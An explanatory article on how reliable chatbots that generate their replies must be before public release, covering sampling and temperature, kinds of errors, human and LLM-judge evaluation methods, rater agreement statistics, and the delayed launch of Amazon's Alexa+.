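# How Reliable a Chatbot That Generates Its Replies Must Be Before Release to Real Users

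## What generated replies are and how they fail

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in writing or speech. Each message from the user or the system is called a turn. Shops and banks use chatbots for customer service, governments use them to answer questions about permits and benefits, and many people now ask them about their health. Most histories begin with ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA used a small set of rules and keywords to produce either a preprogrammed response or a variation on what the user had just typed, according to *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, a review of 122 studies by Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023).

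For decades most of ELIZA's successors also relied on text that people had written in advance. A chatbot built on a large language model instead composes each reply when the user writes, so an organisation cannot read the replies before releasing the chatbot to the public. The organisation has to decide how fluent, accurate and free of repetition the replies must be, and then judge from a sample whether they meet that standard.

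### Scripted, retrieved and generated replies

A scripted reply is text that people wrote and approved beforehand, and the system only selects it. For example, when a customer types "where is my parcel", a rule matches the word "parcel" and the system sends a fixed text with a tracking link. People also write retrieved replies, but the system finds them by searching a large collection, such as years of answers from a help desk, for the best match to the question. *Arabic Chatbot Technologies in Education* (2025) makes the same distinction between scripted systems, which follow fixed rules, and retrieval systems, which search a corpus. A generated reply is new text that a language model composes word by word when the user writes.

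If a system has four hundred scripted replies, a lawyer can read them all, and testers then only need to check whether the system picks the right one. It may well pick badly, but it cannot invent a refund policy. A collection of retrieved replies may be too large for anyone to approve line by line, but it is finite and exists before launch. Organisations accept the loss of control that comes with generated replies because, as *Lighthouse* (2026) argues, such systems can handle a much wider range of open-ended requests.

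Many working systems combine generated and scripted replies. *Quality Assurance of Generative Dialog Models in an Evolving Conversational Agent* (Borg, Hagelborn and colleagues, 2022) describes Emely, a chatbot that plays the interviewer so that newcomers to Sweden can practise job interviews in Swedish. A language model composes most of Emely's replies, but the software bypasses the model when a learner asks about the salary, sending a fixed refusal to discuss it, and when the input is abusive, sending a fixed request to change the subject. According to Braggaar and colleagues, scripted replies were still common in customer service in 2023, with a recent shift towards generated ones.

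### How a language model composes a reply

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program draws one at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. Repeating this produces a sentence.

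In a chatbot, the text so far is the whole conversation, along with any instructions the operator has placed before it. The model answers a question the same way it continues any other text. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the likeliest next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. The model does not look up the answer in a record of facts. If it draws a wrong token, that token becomes part of the text on which all later tokens depend.

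How the program should draw is a practical matter. If it always takes the likeliest token, Jurafsky and Martin explain, the text comes out generic and often repetitive; if it draws strictly by probability, enough rare tokens get in to make some sentences odd. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature. The model gives each token a score, and the program divides every score by the temperature τ before turning scores into probabilities, so that token i with score uᵢ gets

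pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The four words above have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

The same question can therefore get different answers. With the probabilities at τ = 1, two people who type the same five words get the same sixth word only about one time in three. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the likeliest token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different texts when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts varied because computers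 round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits. The order varies with the number of other requests on the server. Rewriting the software to keep the order constant made all 1,000 texts identical, but the software ran slower. Some operators cannot lower the temperature at all. GPT-5, for example, gave its users no temperature setting, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

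A chatbot can change its verdict when asked the same question again. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true. In mid-2025, with the small model GPT-5 mini, the answer matched the published finding all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses, never for 13.9%, and only some of the time for the remaining 13.2%. Newer models may do better, but one correct answer in a test is limited evidence of what the next person to ask the same question will get.

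A developer cannot list and review every possible reply. If only four tokens were plausible at each step, a twenty-token reply could take 4²⁰ forms, more than a trillion, for one question in one wording after one particular conversation. A perfectly repeatable model would give only one reply per input, but nobody can list all the inputs either.

### Fluency, factual accuracy and repetition

A hypothetical town library has a chatbot whose only source is one page of rules. Under these rules, members can renew a book online twice, unless another reader has reserved it. A mother asks the chatbot whether she can renew her nine-year-old daughter's books online.

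Fluency is whether a reply is well formed, natural and understandable as language, whether or not it is true. "Renewing of online you can daughter twice book" fails. "This may be possible in cases where it applies" also fails, because although it is grammatical, it tells the mother nothing useful. Instructions for judging fluency deliberately exclude truth. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, with the example "Tree happy run sky computer always", to 4 for flawless prose, and instructs the judge to ignore factual content. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs the judge not to lower the score even for implausible claims. Both papers use a language model as the judge.

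Factual accuracy is whether what a reply states is true. "Yes, as often as you like" is false. Groundedness is whether a reply contains only what the supplied source documents support. "Yes, twice, and we will text you a reminder before the books are due" is ungrounded even if the library does send reminders, because the page of rules contains nothing about them. If the library sends none, the reminder is a hallucination, something invented and presented as fact. (The term also covers a response to something the user never wrote, such as an apology for a lost card that nobody mentioned.) "Yes, twice" is true and grounded but incomplete, because it leaves out the exception for reserved books, and a mother who relies on it may end up with a fine. Each operator decides whether an incomplete reply counts as an error, and the decision can change a system's reported accuracy a good deal.

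A grounded reply can also be false. If the library cut the limit to one renewal last week and nobody updated the page, "twice" is grounded in the page but no longer true.

Repetition is the system stating or asking again what it has already stated or asked. Suppose the mother then asks whether her daughter can renew the loans herself. The system may send its previous reply again word for word. It may reword that reply as "You can extend each loan two times on the website", which still doesn't answer her question. Or it may ask how old the daughter is, although the mother gave the age in her first message. Software can easily catch verbatim repetition by comparing strings, but this misses rewording. To catch rewording, Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) suggest comparing numerical representations of meaning in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*.

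Galetzka and colleagues also write the qualities as functions, which shows what a rater needs to see to judge each one. Fluency depends only on the reply, while factual accuracy also depends on facts from outside the conversation. Repetition depends on the earlier turns, so a rater who sees single replies out of context cannot detect it. An error rate means little unless it is clear whether it is a share of replies or of conversations. If one reply in a hundred contains an error and errors occur independently, nearly one in ten ten-reply conversations contains at least one.

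### Fluent wording and hidden errors

Current models rarely fail on fluency, partly because of how they learn. In training, a model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it by competent writers. Every sentence gives it practice in grammar, but the renewal rules of one town library may appear once or never. In 2025, Cicek and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's accuracy on their hypotheses had risen from 76.5% to 80% in a year, and they described it as more articulate but not substantially more intelligent. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* instructs its judge to score two fully fluent replies as a tie. Its complaint is that the models' prose sounds like AI, not that it is incoherent.

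Replies can still be garbled. The same instructions list stray symbols, corrupted markup and leaked prompt text as defects. Other components can also introduce errors. Emely's software translates the learner's Swedish into English for the model, translates the model's reply back into Swedish, and reads it aloud, so a learner can hear a muddled sentence even though the model's English was fine.

Readers take good prose as a sign of good information. Cicek and colleagues argue that as AI grows smoother and more confident, its errors become less obvious to users. This is plausible, but their experiment included no users and so did not test it. In February 2025, researchers for a study in *BMJ Open* asked five public chatbots ten questions in each of five areas, including cancer, vaccines and nutrition. Half the answers were inaccurate and incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide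 poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Eickhoff (2026), in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, illustrates the result with a cancer patient who asks about alternative clinics. The patient gets a polished, footnoted answer that reads as if a doctor had written it, but some of its claims are unfounded and its footnotes lead nowhere. A garbled reply puts readers on guard, but a rater with no source to check against may pass a well-written falsehood for the same reason a patient would.

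### Answering from retrieved documents

Most operators who care about accuracy give the model documents to draw on rather than let it answer from its training alone, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Software first cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space, with similar meanings close together. When a question arrives, the software turns it into an embedding too, finds the nearest passages, and gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model still composes its reply token by token, so the user reads generated text even though the system retrieved passages to help produce it.

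The passages make the right words much more probable. They do not guarantee them, and several sorts of error survive:

- The search returns the wrong passage, say the rules for films instead of books, or it finds the rule and misses the exception two pages further on.
- The passage itself is wrong or out of date.
- The model drops a condition, blends the rules for adults with those for children, or fills a gap from its training.
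- No passage contains the answer. The system ought to admit this, but after a question the likeliest continuation is an answer.
- The reply is true and supported but beside the point. Galetzka and colleagues have a nice example, in which someone asks when *Pulp Fiction* came out and learns that Uma Thurman is a very popular actress.

Vague questions can also lead a chatbot to retrieve the wrong documents. Jurafsky and Martin cite research in which language models made wrong assumptions about what the user wanted instead of asking clarifying questions. A groundedness check would catch the dropped condition only if the raters also looked for omissions, and it would never catch the outdated page.

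### Evidence before release

Since nobody can read every reply, the evidence has to come from samples, and the smaller the sample, the wider the range of true error rates that fit it. Developers can collect it in several ways, here roughly in order of rising cost and realism:

- Automatic scores. A program runs the system on set questions and computes a number, such as the overlap with a model answer or the verdict of an LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater. This is cheap enough to repeat after every change, but it measures only what someone thought to program. Borg and colleagues drew up 38 requirements for Emely and designed automated tests for 15 of them; six of the tests could detect meaningful differences between versions.
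- Expert review. Librarians or doctors check replies against the source. They catch errors that others miss, but they work slowly, and the questions are usually ones that colleagues wrote.
- Raters in test conversations. Paid people chat with the system, or read whole conversations, and score them. Repetition first becomes visible here.
- Simulated users. An actor or a language model plays the user from a brief, for instance a worried parent who gives the facts in the wrong order. A language model in the role is cheap, so this item can fall out of order on cost.
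- A pilot, in which a limited number of real people use the system under observation. For the first time the questions are ones that users actually have.
- Gradual release to a growing share of the public, sometimes with a random comparison of two versions, an A/B test. The operator can stop at any stage, but by then some errors have reached people who acted on them.

In 2021 the question of whether and how to release such systems still fell largely to research groups. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) discussed chatbots that learn to converse directly from large collections of dialogue. They worried mainly about harm from offensive output, like that of Tay, which Microsoft shut down in 2016, or from bad advice in an emergency. They proposed that a team consider eight matters: the intended use, the audience, the benefits and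 harms it can imagine, tests for those, the views of outsiders, policies to limit damage, openness towards users, and a way for feedback to improve the model. They applied the list to two imaginary releases. A team publishing the model itself might release it in stages, or only on request. A team opening a small web demo might first try it on a smaller group resembling the intended audience, set a minimum age, close access after a certain number of users, and withdraw the demo if new harms appear. They acknowledged that their tests can reveal particular errors but can never prove that a system has none. They offered the framework as an aid to deliberation and did not want it to block beneficial research except in extreme circumstances. None of its eight parts asks the team to set, before testing, a level of performance that the system must reach.

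A year later, Borg and colleagues, working on Emely, also found no guidelines on which to base quality targets, so they set the thresholds by experiment. They kept the values secret because the business depended on them.

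## How people are asked to judge conversations

Automated tests covered fewer than half of Emely's requirements. For the rest, people have to hold or read conversations and judge them, and their judgments depend a good deal on the question they are asked. Developers can ask them to give a mark out of five, choose between two chatbots, or list errors, and the same chatbot can do well by one method and badly by another.

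Researchers developed many of these methods between 2019 and 2022 on chatbots built for small talk. Those chatbots and their scores are long out of date, but the methods are still used, often with a language model in place of the human rater.

### Marks on a scale

In the simplest design, a crowdworker (someone paid to do small tasks online) chats with the system for a few minutes and then rates it. In ConvAI2, a 2018 competition for small-talk chatbots, crowdworkers answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. They rated 100 conversations for each of nine systems.

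In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) describe two problems with asking people to rate chatbots on a numerical scale. Some raters are more generous than others, and the first chatbot a rater meets affects the score they give the next. A 3.2 in one paper therefore can't safely be compared with a 3.4 in another, and a team with a new model has to pay for fresh ratings of the old ones. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found that ratings also shifted with the day they were collected, perhaps because the pool of crowdworkers changed, so they ended up testing all their models at the same time.

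*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compares an ordinary rating scale with three alternatives. Crowdworkers did not talk to a chatbot themselves, but read 50 Reddit conversations with replies from three small neural models. They judged the replies for readability, which is close to fluency, and for coherence with the topic. Forty people used an ordinary scale from 1 to 6. Forty others saw a human-written reply worth 100 points and gave each model's reply a number from 0 to 999 in comparison. A third group did the same, except that a formula set the value of the human reply, and a fourth ranked the replies from best to worst. For readability, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.59 on the 6-point scale, 0.75 for ranking, 0.83 with the formula and 0.95 with the fixed 100 points. The two methods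 that used numbers from 0 to 999 took about 43 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the 6-point scale.

They concluded that continuous scales give more reliable ratings, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 0.95 is the only one of those four figures that was not statistically significant. Raters with the 100-point reference also gave much the same marks for readability as for coherence (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.1 on the 6-point scale), so they may have been agreeing on one general impression. Newcomers to such work agreed more than experienced raters, but they were the larger group in all four designs, which can by itself raise the measured agreement.

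### Choosing the better of two

Asking raters which of two chatbots is better avoids the problem that some raters score more generously than others. The cheapest version shows the rater a fixed conversation and two possible next replies. Li and colleagues objected that this design hides a chatbot's tendency to repeat itself.

Smith and colleagues have crowdworkers compare two models during a live conversation. The worker plays a character described in two short sentences and exchanges six messages with the chatbot. After each message, the worker sees one candidate reply from each model and answers "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" The worker types a reason for the choice, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply. Because the conversation can mix replies from both models, a habit that takes several replies to show has less chance to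 appear.

*ACUTE-EVAL* asks raters to compare two finished conversations rather than talk to anyone themselves. The conversations appear side by side, with one speaker in each highlighted, and the question is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Li and colleagues chose their wordings by trial. About 20 raters per question compared a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak, repetitive model. With the wording above, 87.5% gave the same answer. For different wordings of a question about which speaker was more interesting, agreement ranged from 86.7% down to 69.6%, with the lowest agreement when raters were asked who was more boring. These figures come from a single hand-picked pair of conversations, and with 20 raters, one person's answer accounts for five points. Wording clearly matters, but the trial was too small to settle which wording is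 best.

In these conversations, the system talks either to a person or to itself, which researchers call self-chat. Li and colleagues compared seven models both ways, and the models ranked the same except for one from the company Hugging Face. That model narrowly beat three of the others in conversations with people, but in self-chat its conversations degenerated within a few turns and it lost to all six. They recommended self-chat for early development only. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) likewise describes using self-chat to choose settings and conversations with people for the final stage. Self-chat suits small talk better than customer service, since neither side has a real problem to solve, such as a missing parcel.

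### Sensible and specific

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena and a test in which people answer yes or no to whether each reply makes sense in context and, if so, whether it is specific to that context. If someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit many other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer meets both criteria. The chatbot's score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

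Researchers added the second question, whether a reply is specific, because a bot can make sense simply by being vague. They built one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. None of its replies were specific, so the average of its two scores was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT. Any test that only penalises errors has the same weakness, so an operator who counts only falsehoods could approve a chatbot that declines to answer.

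Google used the two questions in two settings. In one, models replied to 1,477 fixed openings of one to three turns, and five crowdworkers labelled each reply. In the other, crowdworkers chatted freely with the bot for 14 to 28 turns and labelled each of its replies, with at least 100 conversations for most systems. Meena scored 79% in these free conversations and people scored 86%. The fixed openings were too short to expose repetition, but about a third of the free conversations with an earlier version of Meena contained repetition towards the end. In one, it repeatedly said it would love to go to Japan. A rule that discarded candidate replies sharing long runs of words with earlier turns raised Meena's score from 74% to 79%.

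The instructions told raters to count factually wrong replies as not sensible, but raters had only their common sense to go on. In one published conversation, Meena says it lives in southern Arizona and has plenty of surfing there. A rater who knows that Arizona has no coast will catch that error, but common sense would not reveal a wrong renewal limit for the town library.

### Agreement between raters

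Google's crowdworkers agreed with each other 76% of the time on whether a reply was sensible and 66% on whether it was specific. That sounds fair until one considers that two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the share of cases in which the raters disagree, and Dₑ is the share we would expect from shuffling all their labels at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two raters and yes/no labels, Dₑ = 2ab/(n(n − 1)), where a is the number of "yes" labels, b the number of "no" labels and n the total. In the table, two raters check ten replies for errors, so n = 20.

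| | Both see an error | Neither does | Only one does | Raw agreement | Dₑ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors common | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Errors uncommon | 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Errors rare | 0 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

In the middle row there are 4 "yes" and 16 "no" labels, so Dₑ = 2 × 4 × 16/(20 × 19) = 0.34. The raters disagree on 2 replies in 10, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.34 = 0.41. In the last row the raters agree on nine replies out of ten, but alpha is zero because they disagree about the only possible error in the sample, so there is no evidence that they can recognise the same errors. Alpha becomes less informative as chatbots improve. A team that wants to know whether its raters agree should have them label a sample with plenty of errors, and publish the counts as well as alpha.

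For Meena, alpha was 0.42 for sensible and 0.30 for specific. This level of agreement is tolerable for an average over more than a thousand replies, where random disagreements largely cancel out, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one particular reply was acceptable. Much of the recent literature instead reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects two raters' agreement for chance slightly differently and is interpreted on the same scale.

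### Labelling named errors

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) narrowed the questions in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. In their method, ABC-Eval, raters mark whether each chatbot reply in a conversation shows a defined behaviour. The initial 16 behaviours included contradicting something the bot said earlier, inappropriately repeating information, getting an encyclopaedic fact wrong and ignoring what the user just wrote.

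Forty-six students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns each with four chatbots. A separate group of 125 experienced annotators from the company Surge HQ labelled them. Each annotator first practised on three prepared conversations with an answer key, and only those who made few mistakes on the third could continue. In the first pilot, raters had up to nine labels to watch for at once, and agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.18. In the second, each task covered only one to four related labels, and alpha rose to 0.49. The second group was better educated, which explains some of the rise, but among graduate-level raters alone, alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

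Annotators also judged the same 400 conversations in three older ways. They rated each reply on 1-to-5 scales, rated each whole conversation on 1-to-5 scales, and chose between two conversations. A second person repeated the work on 100 conversations. Annotators agreed more on most of the error labels than on most of the scales and comparisons.

Error labels also detected more differences between chatbots. The researchers compared four chatbots, which make six pairs, using 32 conversations per chatbot. All six pairs differed detectably on the label for factual errors, and four did on a scale for the overall quality of each reply. Only one pair did when raters judged the overall quality of whole conversations, whether they used a scale or chose between two conversations. Error labels took longer than judging whole conversations. The median time per conversation was 2.8 minutes for a whole-conversation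 scale, 4.4 for a comparison, 15.2 for the final set of error labels and 19.9 for scales on each reply. At $20 an hour, rating 400 conversations would cost about $370 with whole-conversation scales and about $2,000 with error labels.

Finch and colleagues tested how well each label predicted the students' own rating of the conversation. Contradictions, irrelevant replies, lapses of common sense and a lack of empathy all predicted it. Factual errors predicted it poorly, most likely because the students had nothing to check the facts against, though the study did not test this. One of the chatbots also made very few factual errors, which may also have contributed. Either way, a developer who relies on satisfaction scores can miss a chatbot that people enjoy talking to but that misinforms them.

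### Which method detects a difference

Smith and colleagues asked which evaluation design most easily shows that one model is better than another. They compared BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with three related models. The first was the same model without a minimum reply length, the second had 90 million parameters, and the third was as large as BlenderBot but had no special training on dialogue. The table gives the share of comparisons that BlenderBot won on the preference question.

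| BlenderBot against | Choice of reply | Choice of conversation | Choice of self-chat | Yes/no for each reply | Mark from 1 to 5 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, short replies allowed | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best in every comparison. Choosing between replies worked best when one model often failed to make sense in context, which people easily notice while chatting. Viewing two conversations side by side made differences in length easy to see. Scores given at the end of a conversation were best at distinguishing the large model from the small one. Each comparison took roughly four to six hours of paid work.

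The table's results are open to some doubt because Smith and colleagues assumed that BlenderBot was better and treated a higher win rate for it as the sign of a better method. They also chose which turns to count, and how to count them, to make the margins as large as possible. The first row may show only that crowdworkers like long replies, and someone looking up a renewal rule might not want them.

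The win rates don't apply to any current chatbot, and which design is most sensitive seems to depend on the pair of models. The experiments' findings about raters are more likely to last. Raters' standards drift from day to day, and they agree more when the question is narrow. Smith and colleagues also found that the last few replies had the most influence on the final rating, so a single rating may give too little weight to an error near the start.

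### Better than the last version, or good enough to release

Asking raters to choose between two conversations works well when a team has changed its prompt or model and wants to know whether the new version is better. Each pair takes a few minutes, and a rater's generosity cancels out because the same person judges both versions. The result is a win rate, such as 62%.

A team cannot use a win rate to decide whether to release a chatbot. The library's new chatbot could beat the old one 62% of the time while both still promise text reminders that the library never sends. The team needs to know how many replies or conversations contain an error, which requires yes/no labels for named errors from raters who have the page of rules in front of them. The team can then compare a result such as 14 wrong replies in 500, or 2.8%, with a pass mark. A pass mark of 4 out of 5 on a rating scale is a poor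 standard because the meaning of a 4 depends on which raters are working that day.

Both Google and Li and colleagues included conversations between people. Being liked as much as a human seems good enough for a chatbot that makes small talk, but not for one that gives information, because raters can like two sets of answers equally even when one is much less accurate. The operator would learn more by having raters label errors in the librarians' answers too and comparing their error rate with the chatbot's.

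Raters using error labels find only the errors that somebody thought to name. Smith and colleagues made raters write down why they preferred a reply, which is a cheap way to discover errors that belong on the list. Error labels also become expensive when errors are rare, as with Amazon's assistant Alexa+, where the aim is close to zero errors. None of these experiments involved real users. The systems talked to students, crowdworkers or themselves, which may not behave like the Alexa owners who talked to Chirpy Cardinal, a chatbot that generates its replies.

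### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives the conversation, a question or checklist, perhaps the source documents, and an instruction to return a verdict in a fixed form. The prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) combines two of the older designs. The judge reads two conversations about the same reference material, decides which assistant did better, and assigns the one bad reply in the worse conversation to one of seven kinds of flaw. Under the prompt's rules, evasion or a needless refusal counts as much as a factual mistake. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) had already tested language models as judges, using 1,634 replies that people had labelled twice for ABC-Eval as the answer key.

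On narrow pass/fail questions, judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests spoken conversation, the judge agreed with human raters on 82.6% of verdicts, and the raters agreed with one another on 79.3%. The raters could see the judge's evidence, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The best judge in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.87 over 1,712 verdicts on written criteria. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label every turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. On those easier turns, the judge's agreement with them was 0.93 when it answered yes or no and 0.63 when it used a scale.

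Whole conversations are harder to judge. In *ToolTurns* (2026), kappa was 0.68 for whether the assistant completed the task and 0.53 for the quality of the dialogue. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), across 360 conversations, it was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, which would cover contradiction and repetition. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) measured whether a model kept, softened or dropped its claim after a user disagreed. The judge's kappa with a person was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people.

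Automated checks for factual errors range from excellent to useless. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with the majority of five doctoral students on 99 of 100 trivia questions. On replies from mental health chatbots, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that judges from the GPT family missed 90.7% of hallucinations. Another model, o3, caught every omission, but fewer than one in five of its flags were correct. An older detection program in the same study passed every reply, which still gave it an accuracy of 86% to 90%.

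Advice to a distressed person has no single short answer that the judge already knows, as trivia does, so the judge may fall back on how the reply sounds. When an LLM graded answers to a Polish legal examination, it overvalued style and length and rated some fatally flawed answers as nearly passing, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025). *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, including length, and reports that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several. The examples in the judge's prompt can also distort its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that were mostly acceptances raised a system's measured accuracy by up to 26.8 points, while mostly negative examples did not lower it. Some of the judges in these studies are a generation or more behind current models. Newer ones may do better, but a team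 can't know that about its own judge without checking.

Many checks of judgements are limited. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), one author reviewed 80 judgements and agreed with 92.5% of them on quality. *DialFork* (2026) used a more careful procedure. The researchers chose their judge using three kinds of task, then tested it unchanged on two new kinds. But they had so few conversations that the confidence interval for agreement between the human raters ran from 0.28 to 0.86.

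*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that different judges also give the same systems different absolute scores but rank them in a similar order. An uncorrected judge may therefore be adequate for picking the better version, but its scores need correction when they are used to decide whether a system meets a pass mark.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A judge that makes mistakes gives a biased pass rate, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) complains that researchers typically publish that rate without even a confidence interval. The remedy is to have people label a small random sample that the judge also labels. One way to use the sample is prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes as

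corrected rate = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the judge's pass rate on a large set of replies, and m is the number of replies in the human-labelled sample. For each reply in that sample, Ŷ is the judge's verdict and Y is the human one, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The sum measures how much the judge overrates the replies.

Suppose the library requires 95% of replies to be accurate. A judge reads 2,000 test replies and passes 96%, so the chatbot appears to qualify. Librarians then use the rules to check 200 more replies from the same kind of conversation, and the judge marks the same 200.

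| | Librarians: correct | Librarians: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 180 | 12 | 192 |
| Judge: wrong | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

Out of 200 replies, the judge was too generous on 12 and too strict on two, a net excess of 10, or 5 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is therefore 96 − 5 = 91%. Its variance is the sum of two terms. The judge's pass rate on the large set contributes 0.96 × 0.04/2,000, which is tiny. The correction contributes (0.07 − 0.05²)/200, where 0.07 is the share of replies on which the judge and librarians disagree and 0.05 is the net excess. The 95% confidence interval is about 87.3% to 94.7%, so the chatbot fails.

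The librarians' 200 labels alone give 91%, plus or minus 4.0 points, and adding 2,000 verdicts from the judge only reduced the margin to 3.7 points. The judge caught 6 of the 18 errors. If it had disagreed with the librarians on two replies, once in each direction, the margin would have been 1.9 points, which would take about 900 human labels without the judge. A refinement of the method allows for a weak judge by estimating from the data how much weight to give its verdicts, from 0 to 1.

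*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that with very few labels, the correction can do worse than ignoring the judge. The software it describes does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labelled items. A release decision needs far more than 15, since a sample that small may well contain no errors.

The librarians' mistakes, such as checking against an outdated page, also carry over into the correction. People have to label a fresh sample whenever the model, prompt or subject changes, because a judging method can perform differently on different data. In the mental health study, the same method caught 9.3% of hallucinations in one dataset and 1.6% in another.

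## Amazon's Alexa+: showing that errors are close to zero

Amazon launched its voice assistant Alexa in 2014, and for the first ten years its replies were mostly scripted. Thousands of hand-written rules matched what a person said to an action or a stored answer. In Alexa+, language models compose the replies and decide which devices and services to operate. Amazon had already let university teams try generated chat on Alexa owners in a competition, with Chirpy Cardinal among the entrants. The closest Amazon came to a public standard for the new assistant was in January 2025, when Rohit Prasad, who led its artificial general intelligence team, told the Financial Times that "hallucinations have to be close to zero." He called this an open problem for the whole industry and gave no figure. The article also ran in The Irish Times as *Amazon races to transplant Alexa's 'brain' with generative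 AI*.

### From the 2023 demonstration to release

Amazon first showed a generative Alexa in September 2023 and promised a free preview in the United States soon afterwards. The preview never reached the wider public. A former employee told Goldman (2024), in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, that the system "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria". Amazon evidently had a pass mark of some kind, then, although nobody has published it. (A spokesperson called the former employees' details dated.)

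Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the launch that Amazon had aimed internally for a test version in early 2024 and missed that target by about a year. Some early testers complained that the assistant droned on. In internal tests, some Alexa gadgets stopped working.

In November 2024, *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot* (Del Rey, 2024) reported that people who had tried the new Alexa gave it a satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, against a target of 5.5. Del Rey does not give the number of testers. A known target and a score that missed it are more than most cases in this field provide, but satisfaction is a poor stand-in for accuracy, as Finch and colleagues found with their students.

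Employees worried most about latency, the wait between a request and the response. Prasad named it as a hurdle in January alongside hallucination and reliability, and one employee told the Financial Times that the assistant had to work "close to 100 per cent of the time". Speed and reliability conflict, as the engineer Luu Tran explained at an Amazon conference in December 2025, according to a machine-made transcript in Kazuya's *Building and managing conversational AI at scale*. People who ask for the lights expect them almost at once. A model is more likely to act correctly if it first writes out its reasoning, but writing is by far the slowest thing it does, so Tran advised using this technique in development but not in the live system.

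In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Amazon had delayed the public release of Alexa+ by at least a month, partly because the assistant was giving wrong answers to test questions (PYMNTS, *Amazon Reportedly Delaying Updated Alexa Over Incorrect Answers*). Amazon unveiled Alexa+ on 26 February and opened early access in the US on 31 March without several promised features, according to iPhone in Canada's *Alexa+ Early Access Debuts, But Key Features Missing For Now* (2025). The number of wrong test answers was never made public, either for February or for the end of March.

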